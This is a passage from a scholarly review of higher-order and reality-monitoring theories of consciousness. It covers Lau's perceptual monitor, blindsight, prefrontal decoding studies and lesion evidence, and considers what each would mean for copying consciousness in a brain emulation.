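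Her belief system then receives this output and follows the pointer to the sensory state. Because the output marks the signal as reliable, she becomes strongly disposed to believe that there is a red dot in front of her and that she is seeing it. Her other beliefs don't remove this disposition. If the experimenter truthfully tells her that the screen is blank, she may accept this, but the dot will still seem to be there. Phillips and Brown report that Lau calls this property "assertoric force", a tendency to be believed that a person has to inhibit if she knows better. Michel uses it to explain why nobody can reason away a headache. In a popular essay, *Is consciousness a battle between your beliefs and perceptions?* (Interalia Magazine), Lau argues that we trust the monitor over our rational beliefs because it is usually right. He takes some primates' amusement at magic tricks as evidence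 that they too feel a conflict between what they see and what they know.

If the monitor missed the signal at address 101, the woman's visual system would still represent the red dot, but she would be unaware of seeing it and would have no urge to believe it was there. Michel concludes that she would not consciously see the dot in any sense, though she might see it unconsciously.

This is a higher-order theory because the monitor's output is about the woman's own sensory state. But it requires much less of her than Rosenthal's version does, since she needs neither a thought about herself nor the concept of seeing. Phillips and Brown call this a "de-intellectualized" higher-order theory. Like the joint-determination view, it rules out a mismatch of colour between the two states.

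Imagination is harder to explain. Michel writes that a state is conscious when the monitor sends the belief system a pointer to it, and one of his example verdicts is that the signal is "internally generated". This suggests that a woman who imagines a red dot is conscious of it because of a pointer with that verdict, which would explain why imagining the dot feels like something but does not tempt her to believe the dot is there. Phillips and Brown, by contrast, summarise Lau as saying that a state becomes conscious when the monitor tags it as perception rather than noise, which leaves it unclear what tag an imagined dot would get. Anyone building an emulation would need to know which rule is right, because people have conscious mental images.

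An emulation could contain an accurate visual cortex and an accurate monitor and still fail because the monitor's pointers led to the wrong places. If its makers rearranged the stored visual cortex to save memory, they would have to update every address that the monitor uses.

### How experiences feel

The theory aims to explain why some states are conscious and others are not, but Michel admits that it doesn't explain why seeing red feels different from seeing green. To explain that difference, he and Lau add quality space theory, which Rosenthal and others developed. Someone could accept the monitor but combine it with a different account of how experiences feel.

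Quality space theory holds that red and green look different because people can tell them apart, whereas people ordinarily suppose the reverse. A surface looks red to someone if she can tell it very easily from green, fairly easily from yellow, and less easily, to about the same degree, from orange and pink. If we describe every colour in this way, we get a quality space, in which red is near pink and far from green. The distance between two colours could be d′, a measure of how well she tells them apart. We can draw this map without knowing in advance what red feels like, because we are measuring behaviour.

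Michel connects the two theories through the signal-to-noise ratio. A monitor that tracks this ratio thereby tracks how well the person's senses can detect a feature or the difference between two features. If discriminability determines how things look, the monitor is tracking how things look to her. But detecting a colour and telling it from another colour are different abilities. The woman might detect faint red dots and faint orange dots equally well and still be unable to say which colour a given dot was. A check against noise measures how well she detects the dots, while red's place in quality space depends on how well she can tell red from other colours.

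Lau's solution relies on the pointers. In the visual cortex, similar stimuli activate overlapping groups of neurons, so the address for red is closer to the address for orange than to the address for green. According to Phillips and Brown, Lau's idea is that a monitor that refers to sensory states by address gets the quality space without any extra machinery, because similar experiences have similar addresses. This could also explain why people find it hard to put their experiences into words. The monitor holds only addresses, and the details stay in sensory areas, in a format that doesn't translate easily into language.

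Phillips and Brown object that smell may not fit this scheme, because the brain's smell areas lack the neat spatial layout of its visual areas. Lau answers that physical position does not matter. If we scrambled the positions of the neurons in a mammal's visual system but kept all their connections, he says, the circuit would compute much the same things. This helps emulation, since simulated neurons have no physical positions in the relevant sense. His view also implies that if an emulation lost the similarities between activity patterns, its experiences could feel different, even if it still detected every stimulus. For example, if its makers replaced the patterns for colours with arbitrary code numbers, red would be no closer to orange than to green.

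### Lau's robot

Lau uses a robot to illustrate what would satisfy the theory. In Michel's version, the robot has colour sensors, a reality monitor and a general system for forming rational beliefs. The sensors are noisy, so the red sensor sometimes becomes active when nothing red is present. If the monitor classifies this activity as reflecting the world, the robot acquires a strong disposition to believe that something red is there. If it also has good evidence that nothing red is there, it could report that it knows this but still has the urge to believe otherwise. If someone prevented the monitor from detecting certain signals, the robot would form no perceptual beliefs from them, even though its sensors worked normally.

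If the red and blue sensors give similar enough signals, the monitor will output a pointer to the same address for both, and the robot will form the same belief whichever colour is in front of it. Even if it learned from people that the surfaces differ, it would still say that they look the same to it. If someone asked whether yellow was more like pink or blue, it would answer from its own sensors' responses, not from the physics of light. Michel suggests that this goes some way towards giving the robot a subjective perspective, and that such a robot is as good a guess as any about what a conscious artificial system would be like.

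Neither he nor Lau claims to have proved that the robot would be conscious. Lau acknowledges that intuitions vary, and asks what more plausible candidates there are, mentioning an inactive set of logic gates, brain tissue in a dish, and a simple network that can broadcast information widely. This argument is unlikely to persuade someone who thinks consciousness depends on biology and so would deny that any robot is a candidate. Phillips and Brown add that it is easy to conceive of a "zombie" that has a reality monitor but no experience. Another objection is that the robot is too simple for anyone to take its experience seriously, which bears on how much of a brain an emulation must copy.

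When Lau's robot reports an urge to believe, the report is true because its monitor classified a signal as real and its belief system resisted correction. A mere simulation could produce the same reports, so anyone using the robot as a model for judging an emulation would need to examine the emulation's mechanism.

### Blindsight as a problem with the criterion

The theory explains blindsight by proposing that the monitor keeps using an estimate of noise that was accurate before the injury. Damage to the primary visual cortex reduces activity in the visual system, whether or not a stimulus is present. If the monitor does not update its estimate, it still treats a signal well above the new noise level as too weak to be real. Michel traces this proposal to Lau (2008) and Ko and Lau (2012).

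A numerical example shows how someone could lose the experience of seeing but keep the ability to detect things. Suppose that before the injury, the woman's noise has an average of 0 and a faint dot produces a signal with an average of 2, both with a standard deviation of 1, so her d′ is 2. The monitor's criterion is 1, halfway between the two averages, so it passes 84 per cent of signals and 16 per cent of the noise.

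The injury then shrinks all the activity in her visual system to a quarter of its previous level. The noise still averages 0, but the signal now averages 0.5, and both standard deviations are 0.25. The averages are still two standard deviations apart, so her d′ is still 2. But if the criterion remains at 1, it is now two standard deviations above the average signal. Only about 2 per cent of signals exceed it, and almost no noise does, so when the experimenter asks whether she saw a dot, she will nearly always say no.

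In a forced-choice test, the experimenter instead shows the dot in one of two intervals and asks which one it was in. She can answer well by choosing the interval with the stronger signal, however weak both are, so the criterion makes no difference. The chance that she is right is

P(correct) = Φ(d′/√2) = Φ(1.41) ≈ 0.92

where Φ is the proportion of a normal distribution that lies below a given value. The √2 is there because both intervals contribute noise to the comparison. She is right 92 per cent of the time, just as she would have been before the injury.

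Real patients usually lose some sensitivity too. If the average signal fell to 0.25 and the standard deviations were again 0.25, d′ would be 1. She would then be right in about 76 per cent of forced choices, even though almost none of her signals would pass the criterion. The explanation still works if she loses some sensitivity, but it requires some route by which signals that fail the monitor's check can guide her choices.

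The account implies that she could regain some visual experience without any repair to her visual cortex if the monitor learned to use a lower criterion. With a criterion of 0.25 in the first version of the injury, 84 per cent of signals would pass again. But the account would have to explain why the monitor learns the noise level well enough in healthy people but does not relearn it by itself in the years after an injury.

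Phillips and Brown question whether blindsight patients lack experience. The patients might have faint experiences and be cautious about reporting them. The arithmetic above cannot settle this, because it works equally well if the criterion of 1 is for saying "yes" rather than for becoming conscious. Lau relies partly on two studies of a patient known as GY. In one, experimenters told him to name the interval in which a stimulus had *not* appeared in his blind field, but he named the wrong interval more often than chance would predict. It looks as if the stimulus influenced him but he could not use it as a conscious observer would. In the other, his bets on his own answers matched his accuracy less well in his blind field than in his sighted field.

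Michel suggests that the betting was poor because people also rely on the monitor to judge their confidence, so signals that the monitor misses cannot affect that judgment. He also cites evidence that healthy people do not adjust their confidence in response to information they perceived unconsciously. However, Phillips and Brown say that the doubts about bias and weak awareness also apply to both studies of GY. If they are right, blindsight is weaker evidence for the monitor than Lau thinks.

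### Subjective inflation

A criterion can also be too low for the noise. The activity of visual neurons drifts, so they are sometimes more excitable than usual before a stimulus arrives. If this adds 0.5 to all the activity in the woman's healthy visual system and the monitor's criterion stays at 1, her d′ is still 2, but 93 per cent of signals and 31 per cent of the noise now exceed the criterion.

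| Situation | Average noise | Average signal | Standard deviation | Criterion | Signals that pass | Noise that passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 84% | 16% |
| All activity cut to a quarter | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 2% | Almost none |
| The same, with an adjusted criterion | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 84% | 16% |
| Raised excitability | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 1 | 93% | 31% |

Experimental results match the last row. Michel reports that when visual neurons are more excitable before a trial, people more often report stimuli that were not there. They also rate what they see as more visible and are more confident, but no more accurate. In 2012 Rahnev, Maniscalco and colleagues used magnetic pulses to add noise to the visual cortex, and found that people became less accurate but more confident.

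Lau uses the same idea to explain why people seem to see so much at the edges of the visual field. In several studies, observers reported seeing stimuli there too often and were overconfident about them, an effect called subjective inflation. The monitor may underestimate how noisy peripheral vision is. Winter and Peters suggested in 2021 that it may instead assume the wrong shape for the noise distribution. In either case, weak signals pass the monitor too easily, much as they did in Lau's experiments with unattended patterns.

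Phillips and Brown point out that inflation could mean two things. Peripheral experience may be poor, and people may mistakenly judge it to be rich because they apply a lax standard to unconscious signals. Or the monitor itself may apply the lax standard and classify weak signals as real, in which case the experience would be rich, though unreliable. They find the second reading more interesting because it explains rich experience without claiming, as Block does, that activity in sensory areas is enough for it. However, the monitor only points to sensory states, so a laxer standard could make the woman experience more objects at the edge of her vision but could not add detail that her visual system never represented.

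On the second reading, the criterion would be part of what makes an emulation's experience like the original's. Two emulations with identical visual cortices but different criteria could differ in how much they saw in their peripheral vision.

### Two related models

Stephen Fleming, a cognitive neuroscientist, treats awareness as an inference the brain makes about its own perceptual states. *Learning to be conscious*, by Cleeremans, Achoui and colleagues, describes his proposal as one in which generative models actively monitor perceptual content. A generative model represents how hidden causes produce the signals a system receives, so the system can infer the likely causes from the signals. In Fleming's "higher-order state space", a lower level represents what might be there, such as a red dot, a green dot or nothing, and a higher level represents whether there is any content at all. Awareness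 is compatible with many contents, but unawareness is compatible only with the absence of anything. Fleming thinks this asymmetry could explain why brain activity spreads more widely when people report seeing something than when they report seeing nothing. His model is more explicit about the inference than Lau's theory, but it models what people report about their awareness, so it does not explain why the inference should be accompanied by experience. The distinction between content and no content also differs from the distinction between real and imagined, since an imagined dot has content too.

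Cleeremans and colleagues argue that the brain learns to be conscious. In the simplest version of their theory, one network learns about the world and a second learns about the first network's internal states. For example, if activity in neuron A regularly leads to activity in neuron B, the connection between them contains this information, but no other part of the brain can use it. A third neuron that represented this relation would make it available. Unlike the higher-order thoughts in Rosenthal's theory, such metarepresentations need not involve concepts, and they could occur anywhere in the brain. The theory also requires the system to care about some of its states more than others, to keep learning, and to develop among other agents whose minds it has to model. A copy of an adult brain would inherit the results of the original's upbringing, but it might not meet the requirement to keep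 learning if its makers had frozen its connections to save computing power. Cleeremans and colleagues concede that there is little direct evidence that the brain learns about itself in this way. They also leave open how independent the second network has to be from the first. This matters for building one because, as *Meta-representations as representations of processes* points out, it is hard to say what counts as a metarepresentation when implementing one in an AI system. Any layer of a network responds to the layer below it, but most layers are not monitors.

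### What the monitor might be for

Rosenthal doubts that it is useful for mental states to be conscious. *Three types of phenomenal consciousness and their functional roles* quotes his suggestion that their being conscious may be a by-product of psychological processes that were already in place. Lau disagrees, because on his theory consciousness connects perception to belief. Fleming and Michel go further and propose a reason why a reality monitor evolved, based on how far animals can see.

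Fleming and Michel begin with evidence that conscious vision is slow. In a 2019 experiment by Drissi-Daoudi, Doerig and Herzog, observers watched a moving stream of vertical bars, the first of which had a slight sideways offset. They could say which way it was offset about 75 per cent of the time. But if a bar with the opposite offset appeared up to 450 milliseconds after the first, the two offsets cancelled out and performance fell to chance. Fleming and Michel infer that the observers were not yet conscious of the first bar when the later one appeared, since otherwise the later bar could not have changed what they saw. People react to many things faster than that, so unconscious vision must guide those reactions.

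Slow vision is therefore useful only to animals with time to spare. Water scatters light, so fish see most predators and prey at close range and have to react at once. When vertebrates moved onto land, their visual range increased about a hundredfold, and an animal that noticed a distant predator could consider what to do. Fleming and Michel think this created two problems. An animal that uses its sensory systems to imagine possible routes must not confuse them with what it sees. It also has to decide when to stop gathering evidence and settle on an interpretation, which they call Hamlet's problem. They propose that reality monitoring evolved to solve both, and that consciousness emerged with it.

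This helps explain why the monitor would be separate from fast visual reactions, and it gives an emulator a reason to reproduce the timing of the check as well as its result. But the timing evidence is also consistent with the observers consciously seeing the first bar's offset and forgetting it before they could report it. Fleming and Michel reply that one could say the same about ordinary visual masking, where a second stimulus hides the first, and that few people do. Their reply is reasonable, but it depends on the masking cases being as clear as they assume.

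Peters, in *Reality monitoring decision policies and the slowness of consciousness*, questions another part of the proposal. She takes Fleming and Michel to imply that the monitor slowly picks a single winner among the competing first-order states and tags only that one as real. The monitor might instead follow another policy, such as giving several states different degrees of reality and revising them continuously, and expectations about how stable the world or the tags are could hide this. Emulations that followed different policies might behave alike in a stable scene but differently in one that changed quickly. Even if an emulation followed the right policy, the evolutionary story would explain why animals benefit from sorting their signals, but not why the sorting should feel like anything to them.

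## What the prefrontal cortex represents during perception

Anyone copying a reality monitor would first have to find it in the brain. Lau and many other higher-order theorists look for it in the prefrontal cortex, a region that also supports working memory, planning and decisions. The emulation's builders would need to know what activity in this region encodes, not just that it occurs when people see things, because an error in copying it could change what the emulated person experiences, or only what she thinks about the experience afterwards.

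Most of the evidence comes from decoding. Researchers record a person's prefrontal activity while she looks at faces and objects, and train a program called a classifier to work out from the activity alone which she was looking at. They then test the classifier on other recordings. If it is right 70 per cent of the time when guessing would give 50, the activity carries some information about what was in front of her. This doesn't show that the rest of her brain uses the information, or that the information affects her experience.

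### Copying the content or pointing to it

Suppose the woman consciously sees the red dot. On one reading, her prefrontal cortex represents the dot's redness, size and position a second time. Rosenthal's and Brown's versions suggest this reading because they put the content in the higher-order state. On the other reading, which Michel calls "relationalist", the prefrontal cortex holds only the pointer and the verdict of Lau's theory. Michel explains that if the prefrontal cortex represents the content again, researchers with good enough recordings of it should be able to decode that the dot is red. If it holds only the pointer and the verdict, they should be able to decode whether she is conscious of the dot, but not necessarily its colour.

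Block's *What does decoding from the PFC reveal about consciousness?* (2024) argues that decoding from the prefrontal cortex (the PFC) does not settle whether consciousness is based there. A theory that bases consciousness in the prefrontal cortex needs only pointers there, not the content itself, so a failure to decode the dot's colour would not refute it. Even successful decoding may reflect thoughts that people have about a stimulus after perceiving it. Block rejects higher-order theories, so his first point is a concession to his opponents. He extends it to global workspace theory, on which a perception becomes conscious when a network that includes the prefrontal cortex makes it available for reasoning, decisions and reports.

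Researchers might also be able to decode pointers. The activity pattern of a pointer to the part of the visual cortex that responds to faces presumably differs from that of a pointer to the part that responds to objects. A classifier could learn this difference and tell face trials from object trials, even if the prefrontal cortex represented neither faces nor objects. Decoding broad categories from prefrontal activity is therefore consistent with both pointers and re-representation. Repeated failures to decode details that people plainly experience are more informative, because they count against re-representation.

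Block also describes a mixed view, in which the prefrontal cortex re-represents general features, such as red or rectangular, and points to sensory areas for the exact shade and shape. This would answer the objection that concepts are too coarse to capture what people experience.

Block argues against re-representation with a new version of the problem of mismatches between first-order and higher-order states. He can think that he is seeing a surface as pure red and pure green all over at once, but he has no such experience. Producing one requires a device that tracks the eyes and keeps an image fixed on the retina. Rosenthal could answer that this idle thought is not the automatic, seemingly direct kind that his theory requires. Block replies that no special kind of thought would help, but this assumes that a thought of the right kind could not produce the experience, which Rosenthal would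 dispute. Block's stronger point is that nobody has produced a convincing case of such a mismatch.

The pointer view also rules out one explanation of some experimental results. In several experiments, researchers tracked people's eyes and removed the colour or scrambled the shapes everywhere except where each person was looking, and many people did not notice. If the prefrontal cortex re-represented a normal scene, that would explain why. Lau and Michel cannot use this explanation because a pointer does not itself represent colours or shapes. Block suggests they could instead say that people saw the strange surroundings but did not apply the concepts they needed to notice them.

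### What recordings from monkeys and people show

The strongest evidence that the prefrontal cortex represents what an animal perceives comes from binocular rivalry. When each eye receives a different image, an observer sees first one and then the other, although nothing on the screen changes. Kapoor and colleagues showed monkeys patterns that moved in opposite directions and recorded from electrodes in the prefrontal cortex. The monkeys had no task, but their eyes involuntarily followed whichever motion they saw, which told the researchers what they were seeing. The researchers could decode the perceived direction from the prefrontal activity, and the same classifiers worked when the two patterns alternated on the screen. In a related study, Dwarakanath and colleagues found that one kind of prefrontal activity promoted a switch between images and another promoted stability, which suggests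 that the region may influence what the animal sees.

Other studies look for evidence that the prefrontal cortex distinguishes perception from memory or imagination, as a reality monitor would need to do. Michel cites work by Mendoza-Halliday and Martinez-Trujillo, who found that activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the region, differs depending on whether an animal is seeing an item or remembering it. Tanigawa and colleagues found that the visual cortex represents seen and remembered items similarly, but that the rhythms of lateral prefrontal activity differ between the two. Michel also reports that people with a larger paracingulate sulcus, a fold on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, are better at telling real events from imagined ones. This correlation is weaker evidence because it doesn't show what the tissue does during perception.

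The largest human study is an adversarial collaboration run by the Cogitate Consortium, in which supporters of rival theories agreed in advance which results would count against each. It tested global workspace theory against integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with a network's power to influence itself and locates it mainly towards the back of the brain. Neither is a higher-order theory. The 256 participants looked at clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for between half a second and a second and a half (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025, *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*). The researchers scanned 120 of them with functional MRI, which tracks blood flow, and 102 with magnetoencephalography, which measures the magnetic fields of active neurons. The other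 34 were patients with electrodes inside their skulls.

The classifiers could tell faces from objects using activity from either part of the brain, but they did much better with activity from the back. With the implanted electrodes, they were right more than 95 per cent of the time in posterior areas and about 70 per cent in prefrontal ones. These results held when the researchers trained a classifier on images that mattered to the participants' task and tested it on images that did not, and vice versa. When the researchers combined trials, the posterior electrodes also showed which way a face was turned with about 95 per cent accuracy, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. The prefrontal electrodes showed no sign of this information, and their data were five to nine times more likely if it was absent than if it was present. Magnetoencephalography gave 35 per cent accuracy in prefrontal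 areas, but some of that signal may have leaked from further back.

| What the researchers tried to decode | Accuracy from guessing | Posterior electrodes | Prefrontal electrodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face or object | 50% | Over 95% | About 70% |
| Direction of a face | 33% | About 95% | No better than guessing |

Participants presumably saw which way each face was turned, so the prefrontal cortex ought to carry this information if it re-represents everything people experience. A defender of re-representation could reply that the relevant neurons were too few or too scattered for the electrodes to detect, and that people may have been only vaguely aware of the direction because it never mattered to the task. Someone who thinks the prefrontal cortex only points needs neither reply. But the experiment doesn't confirm the pointing reading either. Participants saw every image clearly, so without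 unseen images for comparison, the researchers could not test whether prefrontal activity shows that someone is conscious of a stimulus. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, an October 2026 paper, similarly limits the challenge to those higher-order theories on which the prefrontal cortex supplies visual content.

Timing is a problem for more of the theories. The prefrontal information about faces and objects lasted only 0.2 to 0.4 seconds, however long the image stayed on the screen. Global workspace theorists had predicted a second burst of activity when the image disappeared, but none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pattern in the main analysis. On Rosenthal's version, the higher-order thought has to last as long as the experience. Either the prefrontal cortex sustained it in a form the electrodes missed, or another region did, or the experience was shorter than people thought.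 Block reports that some researchers take the last possibility seriously, although it means trusting a classifier over people who say they saw the image throughout. Lau's theory could handle the result more easily if the monitor produced a verdict once and that verdict held until something changed. An emulation would then need to copy whatever stored the verdict between bursts.

### The report confound

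Suppose an experimenter asks the woman to press a button whenever she sees the dot. On trials when she sees it, she also decides that she has seen it, remembers the instruction and moves her finger. If her prefrontal cortex is more active on those trials, the extra activity may reflect seeing the dot or any of these other processes. Block has argued since the 1990s that this confound made the prefrontal cortex look more important to consciousness than it is. An emulation that copied this activity badly might still see the dot but have trouble reporting it.

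In response, researchers developed "no-report" experiments. They first use reports to show that another measure, such as an involuntary eye movement, tracks what people experience, and then rely on that measure while people report nothing. *Computational modelling shows evidence in support of both sensory and frontal theories* (Bandara, Rowe and Garrido, 2025) reviews several such studies, in which prefrontal activity usually shrinks but does not disappear. For example, Hatamimajoumerd and colleagues showed people images that were sometimes hidden by a second image. Overall frontal activation depended on whether people had to report what they saw. Even when people reported nothing, though, a classifier that used finer patterns of frontal activity could tell whether they were aware of the image. The classifier's accuracy depended on reporting only in the frontal areas, so these areas were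 probably also involved in reporting.

A monkey that has nothing to report or do may well still notice which way the patterns are moving, and the prefrontal activity may come from the noticing. Block calls this the "bored monkey" problem. Bellet and colleagues tried to leave no time for such thoughts by showing ten pictures a second, each masking the one before, and could still decode the pictures from prefrontal activity. Block answers that the relevant signals arrived only 60 milliseconds after each picture, which he considers too early to be conscious. He also cites evidence that people can match pictures to descriptions at twelve pictures a second, so masking may not prevent later processing. Bellet and colleagues accept that the animals may have perceived the pictures unconsciously.

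Block's best evidence for the problem comes from an experiment by Claire Sergent and colleagues. They played people vowels hidden in noise and recorded their brain activity with scalp electrodes. In some sessions, people had to identify each vowel and say how audible it was. When a vowel was barely audible, activity between 250 and 700 milliseconds later either spread widely through the brain or did not, with few cases in between, and the spread predicted whether people reported hearing the vowel. In other sessions, the vowels were irrelevant, and the researchers sometimes asked people what was on their minds. People tended to answer "the sound" when the activity had spread. The activity spread less widely in these sessions than in the first ones, but it still included parts of the prefrontal cortex.

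Sergent and colleagues conclude that the spread of activity indicates when people are spontaneously aware of a sound. Block objects that asking what is on someone's mind is asking about her thoughts, so the activity may reflect thinking about the vowel. Only 19 per cent of answers were "the sound". Even among vowels that people identified about 95 per cent of the time when asked to, most did not prompt that answer. Block suggests that people may have heard these vowels in the background, as a lecturer thinking about how to answer a question can be painfully aware of a garbage truck outside. If so, hearing can occur without the widespread activity. But the experiment does not establish this, because people busy with arithmetic may not hear a vowel that they can identify when they listen for it.

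Michel and others reply that reliable decoding would require bored animals to have the same thoughts about a stimulus every time it appears, which is unlikely. Block responds that the activity could be automatic, and he mentions Michel's own suggestion that it might represent confidence in what the animal perceives. This response concedes a lot, because an automatic prefrontal state that represents how far to trust a sensory signal is very close to what Lau means by the monitor's verdict. Block acknowledges that his opponents may count some automatic cognition as part of conscious experience, and he asks them to defend that claim. Decoding cannot settle the question, since both sides expect the activity. Damaging or stimulating the prefrontal cortex and observing the effects would test it more directly.

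### A model of inattentional blindness

Bandara and colleagues asked how strongly brain areas influence one another when someone becomes aware of a face. They reanalysed scalp recordings from 30 people in an experiment by Shafto and Pitts. Participants watched for a change in the brightness of a dot while lines jittered in the background and occasionally formed a face. In the first phase, half of them did not notice the face, an example of inattentional blindness. The experimenters then asked about patterns in the background, and in the second phase everyone noticed the face, though it was still irrelevant to the task. In the third phase, participants had to respond to the face. The images were the same throughout.

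The researchers used dynamic causal modelling, which fits a network of connected brain areas to the recordings and estimates how strongly each area drives the others. They compared two models of what changes with awareness. One kept feedback from the prefrontal cortex but switched off feedback to the primary visual cortex from the fusiform face area, a part of the visual system that responds strongly to faces. The other did the reverse. The first model, which fits frontal theories better, received a probability of 53 per cent, against 47 per cent for the second. A third model without either kind of feedback did badly.

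A result of 53 to 47 hardly favours either side. The prefrontal part of the model was also less secure than the rest, because no prefrontal area passed the usual statistical threshold and the researchers chose its location using a more lenient one. Participants became aware of the face only after the questions had led them to expect something, so some of the change may reflect expectation. A broader search of the connections found that, with awareness, the right fusiform area influenced the right prefrontal cortex more, while the left prefrontal cortex influenced the left visual cortex less. A reality monitor in the prefrontal cortex would need the forward connection from the fusiform area to receive sensory signals, but so would a global workspace or a system for thinking about faces.

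### Telling what is seen from what is imagined

Experiments on imagination come closer to testing a reality monitor, because they examine what makes people take a signal to be real. Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, gave each participant a single critical trial, since people quickly learn to expect real images. They concluded that signals from the eyes and from the imagination mix in the visual system, and that people judge the mixture to be real when its strength crosses a threshold.

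Dijkstra, von Rein and colleagues followed this up with brain imaging in *A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality* (2025). They traced the mixture to the fusiform gyrus, a long ridge on the underside of the brain that contains the fusiform face area. The combined strength of seen and imagined signals there predicted, trial by trial, when people would confuse the two. Activity in the gyrus was also linked to a frontal network that encoded the answer as either "real" or "not real". Scientific American's *How the Brain Tells Imagination from Reality* identifies the anterior insula, a fold of cortex hidden beneath the side of the brain, as an area that evaluates the fusiform signal, and CogniFit's *Study Reveals How the Brain Distinguishes Between Imagination and Reality* names the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, on the upper inner surface of the frontal lobe.

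This matches Lau's theory, in which a sensory area represents the detail and a region further forward makes the judgment. In the commentary *Perceptual metacognition beyond confidence*, Nakamura and Lau (2025) interpret the fusiform signals as ones that higher brain regions monitor. However, the experiment asked people to judge whether something was real, so the report confound applies here too. We would expect a binary frontal signal whether the frontal network contained the monitor or was only choosing an answer. The fusiform result is less affected by this problem, and it implies that an emulator would have to copy the strength of sensory signals as well as their content. If the emulation's imagined signals were too strong, even a perfect monitor would classify some of them as real.

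The brain probably doesn't rely on signal strength alone to tell imagination from perception. Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026), in *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?*, argue that neither the richness of sensory detail nor a sense of deliberate control could separate every imagined scene from every real one, since some images, for example, come to mind unbidden. They think a flexible process must weigh such cues, possibly in prefrontal circuits, but they leave its mechanism open.

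An adversarial collaboration has begun to test rival higher-order theories, which disagree about what the monitoring signal is. Lau's theory has a dedicated signal for reality, Fleming's relies mainly on how vivid the internal representation is, and Brown's puts content into the higher-order state itself. Ekhlasi, Olsson and colleagues (2026), in *How does your brain know what's real?*, presented early results at a conference in May. They analysed existing brain scans of people seeing and imagining objects, and used machine learning to align the two sets of activity statistically. They looked for areas where the alignment removed a large difference between seeing and imagining but did not make the object easier to decode. Such an area might mark the difference between reality and imagination without representing any object. They found candidates in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, the upper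 part of the parietal cortex, and the lower left part of the occipital cortex, at the back of the brain.

A content-free signal would fit Lau's theory best, and the dorsomedial prefrontal location is consistent with the fusiform study's findings. But the researchers describe the result as a basis for testing their hypotheses directly, and they have not yet shown that the signal is independent of vividness. Seeing and imagining also differ in effort and attention, which could produce a similar difference in activity.

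### Higher-order states outside the prefrontal cortex

Two of those three candidate areas are outside the prefrontal cortex, and higher-order theories do not require the monitor to be inside it. Gennaro argues that the prefrontal cortex matters mainly for introspection. On his view, when the woman simply looks at the dot, her awareness of seeing it is an unconscious part of the visual experience and can depend on feedback among areas further back in the brain. When she turns her attention to her own seeing, the higher-order thought becomes conscious, and he expects the prefrontal cortex to be involved. If he is right, the Cogitate results do not count against higher-order theories, because participants were attending to pictures rather than to their own minds.

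*Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, a 2026 review of recordings from inside the human skull, concludes that the results are broadly consistent with perceptual consciousness being based in sensory areas beyond the primary ones. This makes Gennaro's position more attractive to a higher-order theorist, but it supports first-order theories at least as well, because they also explain consciousness by feedback between sensory areas. Feedback to the visual cortex might represent that the woman is seeing a red dot, or it might only help to represent the dot. If Gennaro is right, an emulator would need to know which connections play each role in order to copy the higher-order state, and nobody has yet found a way to tell them apart.

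## What damage to the prefrontal cortex does to perception

Recordings show that prefrontal activity accompanies perception, but they cannot show that perception depends on it. To test that, researchers study people who have lost parts of the prefrontal cortex to accidents or to surgery for tumours or epilepsy. They can also disturb the region for a few minutes with magnetic pulses, or with a weak current in patients who already have electrodes in their brains. People with a damaged prefrontal cortex and an intact visual cortex are the nearest real cases to an emulation whose makers copied the sensory areas well and the prefrontal areas badly.

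Prefrontal damage might make the woman looking at the red dot a worse judge of her own seeing, so that she is as confident when she is wrong as when she is right. It might change her experience, for example by making faint dots look fainter. Or it might remove the experience entirely, even though her visual cortex still represents the dot. A higher-order theorist who places the higher-order state in the prefrontal cortex has to expect the experience to disappear if the damage destroys all the tissue responsible for that state. Evidence that patients misjudge their own accuracy does not show that their experience has disappeared, since someone can see two groups of dots clearly and still be a poor judge of whether she picked the larger one.

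### Confidence after prefrontal surgery

Fleming, Ryu and colleagues tested this kind of judgement in *Domain-specific impairment in metacognitive accuracy following anterior prefrontal lesions* (2014). Seven of their participants had lesions (areas of damaged tissue) in the anterior prefrontal cortex, the frontmost part of the region, after surgery for tumours or epilepsy. They compared these seven with eleven people who had had surgery on the temporal lobe and nineteen healthy people.

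In the perceptual task, two circles full of dots appeared side by side for 0.7 seconds. Participants said which circle had more dots and then rated their confidence from 1 to 6. One circle always had 50 dots. The difference in dots shrank after two correct answers in a row and grew after each mistake, which kept the task about equally hard for everyone. In the memory task, participants studied a list of 50 words, picked out which of two words had been on it, and rated their confidence in the same way. Everyone did 200 trials of each task.

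The researchers then calculated each person's metacognitive efficiency. A value of 1 means the person's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones as well as their sensitivity allows.

| Group | Correct answers about dots | Average confidence about dots | Efficiency for dots | Efficiency for memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anterior prefrontal lesions (7) | 65.9% | 3.91 | 0.46 | 1.04 |
| Temporal lobe lesions (11) | 65.6% | 3.83 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
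| Healthy (19) | 64.6% | 4.15 | 0.88 | 1.09 |

The prefrontal patients compared the dots as well as everyone else and were about as confident on average, but their confidence was only about half as informative as their d′ allowed. If a patient's d′ was 1, her ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than those of an ideal observer with a d′ of 0.46. The patients rated their memories normally, so they evidently understood and could use the scale.

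The study's group of seven patients was small, and their lesions extended into other prefrontal areas. The difference between them and the temporal lobe patients fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance on one test and just passed it on another. Judging one's confidence about dots may also be harder than judging it about words, so mild damage to a single system that does both could produce the same pattern. Excluding this would require finding patients with the opposite problem, who judge their perceptions well and their memories badly. The patients had their surgery about two years before testing on average, so they may also have lost some insight into their memories and then recovered it.

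Fleming and colleagues suggest that the anterior prefrontal cortex may represent confidence explicitly, or may keep the standards for confidence steady. If a patient's standard for "fairly sure" drifted from trial to trial, her ratings would become less informative without rising or falling on average. If a reality monitor's criterion drifted, faint stimuli would sometimes look real and sometimes not, whatever their strength. The experiment could not have detected this, because the dots were white on black at full contrast and nobody doubted they were there. The researchers say they did not design the study to investigate visibility. The study is good evidence that prefrontal damage can make people worse at judging their own perception, but it leaves open whether the dots looked any different to the patients.

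### The dispute over magnetic stimulation

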